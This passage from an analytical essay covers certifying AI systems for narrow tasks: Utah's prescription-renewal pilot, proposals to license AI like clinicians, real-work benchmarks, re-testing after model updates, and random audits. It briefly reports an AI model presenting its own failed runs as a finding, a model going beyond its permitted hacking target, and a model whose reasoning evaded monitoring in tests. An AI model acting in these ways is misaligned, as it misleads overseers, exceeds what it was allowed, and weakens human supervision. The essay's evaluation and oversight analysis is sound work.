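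The Office itself points out a weakness in this comparison. A pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may remember her, and an emergency physician can examine her, but a system that exchanges text messages with her can do neither. The system might make as many mistakes as a hurried physician with the same record, or more, and only a direct comparison of the two could show whether it does.

The same memorandum proposes different rules for different drugs:

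- Doctronic should stop renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs.
- Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system should ask about bleeding, planned surgery and new painkillers, and refer the patient to a physician if any answer is yes. She should also see a physician at about 90 days, and one should review her treatment twice a year after that.
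- The system should never renew short courses of steroids by itself, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at 60 days and then every three months.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and see a physician at 90 days.

The Office had said the original list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it now wanted blood tests for some drugs on that list. "Renewing a prescription" turned out to be several tasks with different risks, just as "multiplication" can be several tasks. Setting conditions for each drug is a sensible response, but the state would also need a separate agreement rate for the riskiest drugs, such as blood thinners.

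The memorandum also covered responsibility for mistakes. Doctronic's terms of service had said that the company could not be liable for medical malpractice and had capped many claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals. Its later slides list clearer liability terms, better access to records and the removal of one drug among the pilot's improvements.

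### Late 2026

In early July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first stage about seven months after launch. It also described a second stage in which the company would check 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients. The Office can amend the plan in writing, so the difference may reflect an amendment, though it would be a large one. Even if reviewers found no disagreements, checking 100 cases instead of 1,000 would support a claim of only 97% agreement, rather than 99.7%.

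Utah meanwhile extended the approach to other tasks in October, when it added three pilots, for first prescriptions of acne treatments, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot goes furthest, because neither Doctronic nor Legion may start a patient on a new drug. Its operator, Nolla Health, will have three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The agreement again lasts twelve months and disclaims any endorsement (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). This time the state announced outside evaluators at the launch (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

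Mello had warned of "scope creep". In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she considers most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot low risk but observes that approving one use of AI in healthcare tends to lead quickly to a much larger role. The acne pilot is a new agreement with another company, so Utah has not extended Doctronic's permission. Yet the state approved the acne pilot, the harder task, before Doctronic's easier one had left its first stage. No evidence existed in Utah that AI systems renew prescriptions safely without a physician, so the state can't have based its decision on that.

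### Licensing AI systems like clinicians

Temporary waivers cannot serve as a permanent system, and some physicians have proposed a licence for AI modelled on their own. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman and colleagues, 2025) argues for one, as do Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026). Bressman told ABC News that Utah was already "giving something that is not human a medical license". He and other experts quoted there want AI prescribing to meet standards as rigorous as those for physicians, but they don't oppose it.

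Two features of clinical licensing suit AI systems well. One is a *scope of practice*, the set of things that a type of clinician may do. A dental hygienist can clean teeth but can't perform heart surgery, and a regulator could similarly license an AI system only to renew prescriptions for blood pressure drugs. The other is graded supervision, in which a senior physician first watches a trainee work, later stays nearby in case of trouble, and eventually reviews some cases afterwards. Utah's three stages follow much the same order.

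Utah's officials list four possible long-term models. One is physician licensure, in which the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training, the state would monitor the system through a "digital residency", and the professional licensing division would then handle enforcement. The others are keeping AI under a physician's oversight, relying on evidence from clinical trials, and monitoring systems throughout their working life.

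Supporters of licensing can argue that device regulation worked for IDx-DR because the device has few possible outputs. A language model can discuss almost any illness, and authorising each use separately would be slow. A licence could start narrow and widen if the system performed well. Licensing would also give an authority the power to investigate complaints and suspend the system, which a successful trial before launch does not provide.

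The comparison with physicians is weakest for examinations. A US medical licence is broad, and its examinations test only a sample of what a physician will do. This is tolerable for people, who have also spent years in training, but an AI system's skills are too uneven for a sample to show how well it will do other tasks. A licence based on an examination would therefore lose the main protection of certifying one task at a time. American hospitals offer a better model. Each hospital decides which procedures a surgeon may perform there, and may have a colleague observe the first few before letting her work alone.

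Physician discipline doesn't carry over well either, because a program has no career to lose when its licence is suspended. The deterrent has to work on the company, through liability, fines or lost business. A company may try to avoid liability through its terms of service, as Doctronic's original terms show, so a licensing law would have to forbid such terms. Doctronic reports that it carries malpractice insurance for its AI system, which should at least give an insurer a reason to watch the system's error rate.

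A licensed AI system could also repeat one mistake with every similar patient, whereas a physician's bad habit endangers only her own patients. Doctronic's co-founder imagines physicians with AI support managing thousands more patients than they can now. A residency for an AI system could reasonably be much longer than 1,250 cases, because its later mistakes would reach more people and it can work through cases far faster than a trainee.

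Someone would also have to decide who grants the licence. Physicians understand the risks best, but they have a financial interest in keeping the work. In Utah, a board of five AI specialists, with no physicians, initially oversaw the Doctronic pilot. A joint working group of the AI office and the licensing board now gives physicians more say.

States may not be free to license medical AI on their own. They license medical professionals, but the FDA regulates medical devices, including AI that directly affects a patient's care. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state control, but some experts believe it falls under the FDA's authority. The executives would not tell ABC News whether they had sought the agency's permission. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, but a state licence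 wouldn't exempt a system from federal device law if the FDA decided the law applied.

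## Do certified results hold in real work and after the model changes?

Epoch AI has tested whether AI models could take over its employees' work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the background they needed, use software tools and hand in something a colleague could use.

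Epoch scored the results against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee doing the same task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

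A model can score 65% and still complete far fewer than 65% of the tasks. In October, Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. If a task had ten rubric items and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. It would need about a 93% chance on each item to meet all ten half the time.

Some of the mistakes would have been hard to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

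The choice of tasks understates what the models can do, though. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task that a model masters, no model will meet the standard on the remaining tasks, however much work Epoch has handed over to models. Succeeding most of the time would be far too unreliable for the refund certificate, but it is enough for charts because a person can reject a bad one at a glance.

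The standard may also be stricter than it looks. When METR had software maintainers review human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68%. Epoch's own staff might not always score 100% either.

### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses real projects that clients paid freelancers to do. An agent succeeds at a project only if its result is at least as good as the human professional's. At launch, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

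A reader commenting on the post by Hong and colleagues gives the size of the index as 240 projects in 23 fields. If that is right, the best agent went from 6 successful projects to 99 in thirteen months. According to the same comment, the work was below professional standard in 45.6% of the early failures and incomplete or malformed in another 35.7%. The second kind of failure is much easier to avoid, because an agent can check that it has delivered every file and that each one opens.

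A model can match professionals on two freelance projects in five and still fail every task at Epoch, partly because of how Epoch's tasks were selected. Another reason is probably that a client writes a freelance brief for an outsider, so the brief has to contain most of what the freelancer needs to know, whereas employees rely on things nobody has written down. Neither result would justify certifying a model for a whole kind of work, but a studio that commissions ten similar logos a week could test the model on logos alone.

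### Tasks that need judgement

A model's freelance work can be compared with a professional's version. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that had no such version for comparison. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

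The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar." The newer rating is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of useful designs, unless a model can clear METR's bar without producing useful ones. If the threshold is usefulness, the yes-or-no verdict was "no" in both years, and only the graded rating shows the improvement.

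Certifying work of this kind would be slow. A 99% certificate requires 299 designs without a failure, and a researcher who spent an hour marking each would need more than seven working weeks. Philosophical arguments also have no answer key, so an evaluator has to compare a model's scores with people's. A model that noticed a flaw the human raters had missed would lose marks, just as Doctronic's system would if a physician wrongly objected to a renewal. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

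### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also track how well their models do the work their own researchers delegate. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI post with the same main title, published on 18 November, examined where its agents' performance remains uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), citing that post, reports that agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. The two announcements are compatible, because a system can complete some tasks that take people days and still fail at more than half of those that take two to four hours.

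Naam used the company data to criticise public estimates of time horizons, which give task length in human working time. He calculates that, at 80% success, the public estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the best model available on 1 September, he puts the public estimate at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

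*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report for its new model, concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but has not significantly sped up the process from end to end.

The two sides of Naam's ratios are not directly comparable. The public figures are time horizons converted from a model's score on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured on METR's tasks. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was using in the spring, so a figure of 26.7 hours for 80% success is an extrapolation. The ratios also depend heavily on which model is chosen. If OpenAI's internal figure is 12 minutes in both comparisons, the ratio of 33 implies a public estimate of between six and seven hours for OpenAI's own model, about a quarter of the estimate for the best model.

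A ratio of horizons also makes the gap sound larger than it would be for someone delegating a task. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small difference in success rate corresponds to a large difference in length. Suppose the curve is as steep as METR's was for Claude Opus 4.6. A model with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours would then have these success rates:

| Human time of the task | Predicted from the public estimate | Inside OpenAI |
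|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 96% | 80% |
| About 3 hours | 86% | 46% |

On the short tasks, an employer who trusted the public estimate would still see five times as many failures as expected.

Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument, and they can badly distort an 80% horizon. If one delegated task in six can't be done by anyone, an agent has to succeed at 96% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the same curve, that would shorten its measured horizon about thirtyfold, enough to produce nearly all of the gap with OpenAI. But impossible tasks would lower the predicted success rate on three-hour tasks only from 86% to 72%, so they can't explain why OpenAI's agents achieved 46%.

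### Why real work goes worse than the tests

A likely cause is that benchmark makers prefer tasks that software can mark, and developers train models on the same kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including METR's time horizon. Models that reason before answering improved two to three times as fast on those three as other models. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model for it during training. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data to compare with. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch notes that developers haven't focused their training on work under such limits. The staff trial fits this explanation,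 since models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

Missing context is another cause, and an employer can do something about it. Someone who delegates a task may forget to mention that a colleague tried the obvious approach last month. But supplying more context isn't always enough. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style when it made its cluttered chart.

Context can also affect how long a task is measured to take. METR's timed workers generally get the same instructions as the agents, while an employee who knows a company's software may finish in one hour what would take a newcomer three. The same work then counts as a three-hour task in a public test and a one-hour task inside the company, so the agent's time horizon will look a third as long there even if the agent does equally well.

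Some failures may come from vague rules about what counts as success. Two managers can disagree about whether a research plan is good enough, so an agent that satisfied one could fail with the other. A shared rubric reduces this problem. Vague rules also don't explain mistakes like GPT-6 Astra's token limit, which would have ruined the experiment under any rule.

The last explanation is that staff give agents only the hard work. Epoch's removal of the chart task shows how this can happen, because routine tasks stop appearing in the results once a model does them well. As agents improve, people may give them harder work, so the success rate can stay flat even as their ability rises. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the public forecasts implied, and a changing mix of tasks could be part of the reason. The opposite can also happen,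 because an employee who expects an agent to fail may do the job herself. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often, so the mix was changing.

A company could separate these explanations by giving a random sample of delegated tasks to both an agent and an employee who hadn't seen them, then having someone mark the results without knowing who did the work. If the employee failed too, the task was impossible or the instructions were poor. The refund shop can do this fairly cheaply because its employees handle the same requests every day.

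### What changes between versions

A certificate that holds in real work may stop holding when the provider updates the model. A newer version usually scores better on average but can be worse at the certified task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes results for two versions of a competitor's model, Claude Fable.

| Test | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 17.4% | 31.4% |
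| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 44.5% | 55.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 69.9% | 67.4% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (programming) | 53.5% | 50.9% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical questions) | 60.9% | 58.1% |

The drops are small and could be due to chance. An evaluator would need about 5,400 items per version to reliably distinguish 69.9% from 67.4%, unless she compared the versions item by item. In the medical comparison, OpenAI also used an answer from another model, Claude Opus 5, when Fable 5.1 refused a question. Still, a clinic that had certified Fable 5 for answering medical questions couldn't assume the certificate applied to Fable 5.1 just because the newer model had better professional scores.

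Other changes affect how well people can supervise a system. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. If a certificate for Sol required a second program to read its reasoning and stop suspicious actions, the evidence that this monitor works would no longer apply to Astra, even if Astra did the task better and misbehaved less.

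The same model name can refer to different products. The GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode is slightly different from the one developers use. OpenAI also warns that its test results may differ from what ordinary ChatGPT produces because the instructions and tools aren't the same. On the day OpenAI announced Astra, it said that a new way for its coding program to keep notes during long jobs would become the default within weeks, and that it planned to loosen some restrictions on security work. A company that certified its coding agent that day with the default settings would soon have been using a different setup from the one it had tested.

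The software used to run a model can also affect its results. When METR moved its tests from a program called Vivaria to one called Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, where o3's 50% horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and tools suited those two models slightly better. On the enlarged task collection, the difference almost disappeared, with o3 at 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. Such a change is often harmless, but confirming that requires running the tests again.

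### Testing again after a change

New versions arrive quickly. METR (2026) published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and within fifteen weeks it had also published evaluations of Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. For Mythos 5, METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities with these tasks and would have had to write harder ones to do so.

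For the next version, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, with its own tests as support. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again had ten business days and used five tasks. This may be enough to judge broadly whether a model will greatly speed up AI research, which was METR's purpose, but it would not be enough to renew a hundred separate certificates.

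The shop has only one task to test, and it can start by running the old and new versions on the same requests. If the results differ on nine of 200 requests, the old version might be the one that succeeded on eight of them. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new version would occur only about 2% of the time. The shop would then have a clear warning, even though 200 requests are far too few to compare two separately measured success rates precisely.

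A new version that passes this comparison still has to pass the original test on fresh requests before the certificate is renewed, because both versions could be equally bad. Repeated renewals also give a poor system more chances to pass by luck. If the provider updates the model every month and each version is just under 97% reliable, the chance that at least one of the twelve versions passes the 99-trial test is about 45%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires 180 trials without a failure for each renewal.

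Since a 2022 change in US law, a medical device manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with its device. The plan describes each expected change, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the intended use stays the same. For example, the maker of an eye-screening device could plan to support a second camera model and state in advance the sensitivity and specificity the device must reach with it.

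A plan for the refund assistant might allow the shop to adopt a new release of the same model if the release handles 180 fresh requests without a mistake and breaks no rule about customers' privacy. The plan could also allow changes to the assistant's tone after a smaller test. Giving the assistant authority over refunds above $100 would fall outside the plan and require a new certificate.

The FDA's approach assumes that the manufacturer decides when its device changes. The shop often can't decide when its model changes, because it rents the model from a provider. If the provider offers a fixed version, the shop can ask for it, but only until the provider retires it. Retirement can also make old results impossible to check. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of 33 models in January 2026, in part because some were no longer available. If a model's weights are public, the shop can keep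 its own copy and run it unchanged for years.

### Random audits and withdrawal

Re-testing works only if the shop knows something has changed. Providers may alter a safeguard without announcing it, and customers may start making a new kind of request. Regular checks of randomly chosen conversations can catch both. The last stage of Utah's phased review is meant to do the same for prescriptions.

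Suppose an employee checks 100 random conversations a week, and the shop suspends the assistant if she finds eight or more mishandled requests. An assistant that is 98% reliable has about a 5% chance of being suspended undeservedly in a year. If an update cut its reliability to 90%, the first weekly audit would have a 79% chance of catching the drop. If reliability fell only to 95%, each audit would have a 13% chance of catching it, and the assistant would work below its certified standard for about eight weeks on average. The shop could shorten that delay by combining the results of several weeks, or by checking more conversations just after a known update.

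The employee should choose the conversations at random and not tell the provider which ones. If the shop checked only conversations in which customers complained, it would miss every customer who received too much money. Complaints are still worth reading, because a rare but serious mistake is unlikely to be among the hundred chosen.

Whoever issues a certificate also needs the power to withdraw it, and should state the grounds for withdrawal in advance. A failed audit can lead to a suspension until the assistant passes a new test. A single severe violation, such as sending one customer's address to another, can justify immediate suspension regardless of the success rate. Withdrawal can also be partial, as when Utah's AI office recommended that Doctronic stop renewing flecainide but continue renewing most of the drugs on its list. If audits show that gift-card refunds have started to go wrong,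 the shop can send those to its employees and leave the rest with the assistant.

Suspension is practical only if someone or something else can do the work. A shop that has dismissed everyone who could handle refunds will be tempted to keep a failing assistant running. It needs to keep enough trained staff to take over, or at least an earlier version of the assistant whose certificate is still valid.
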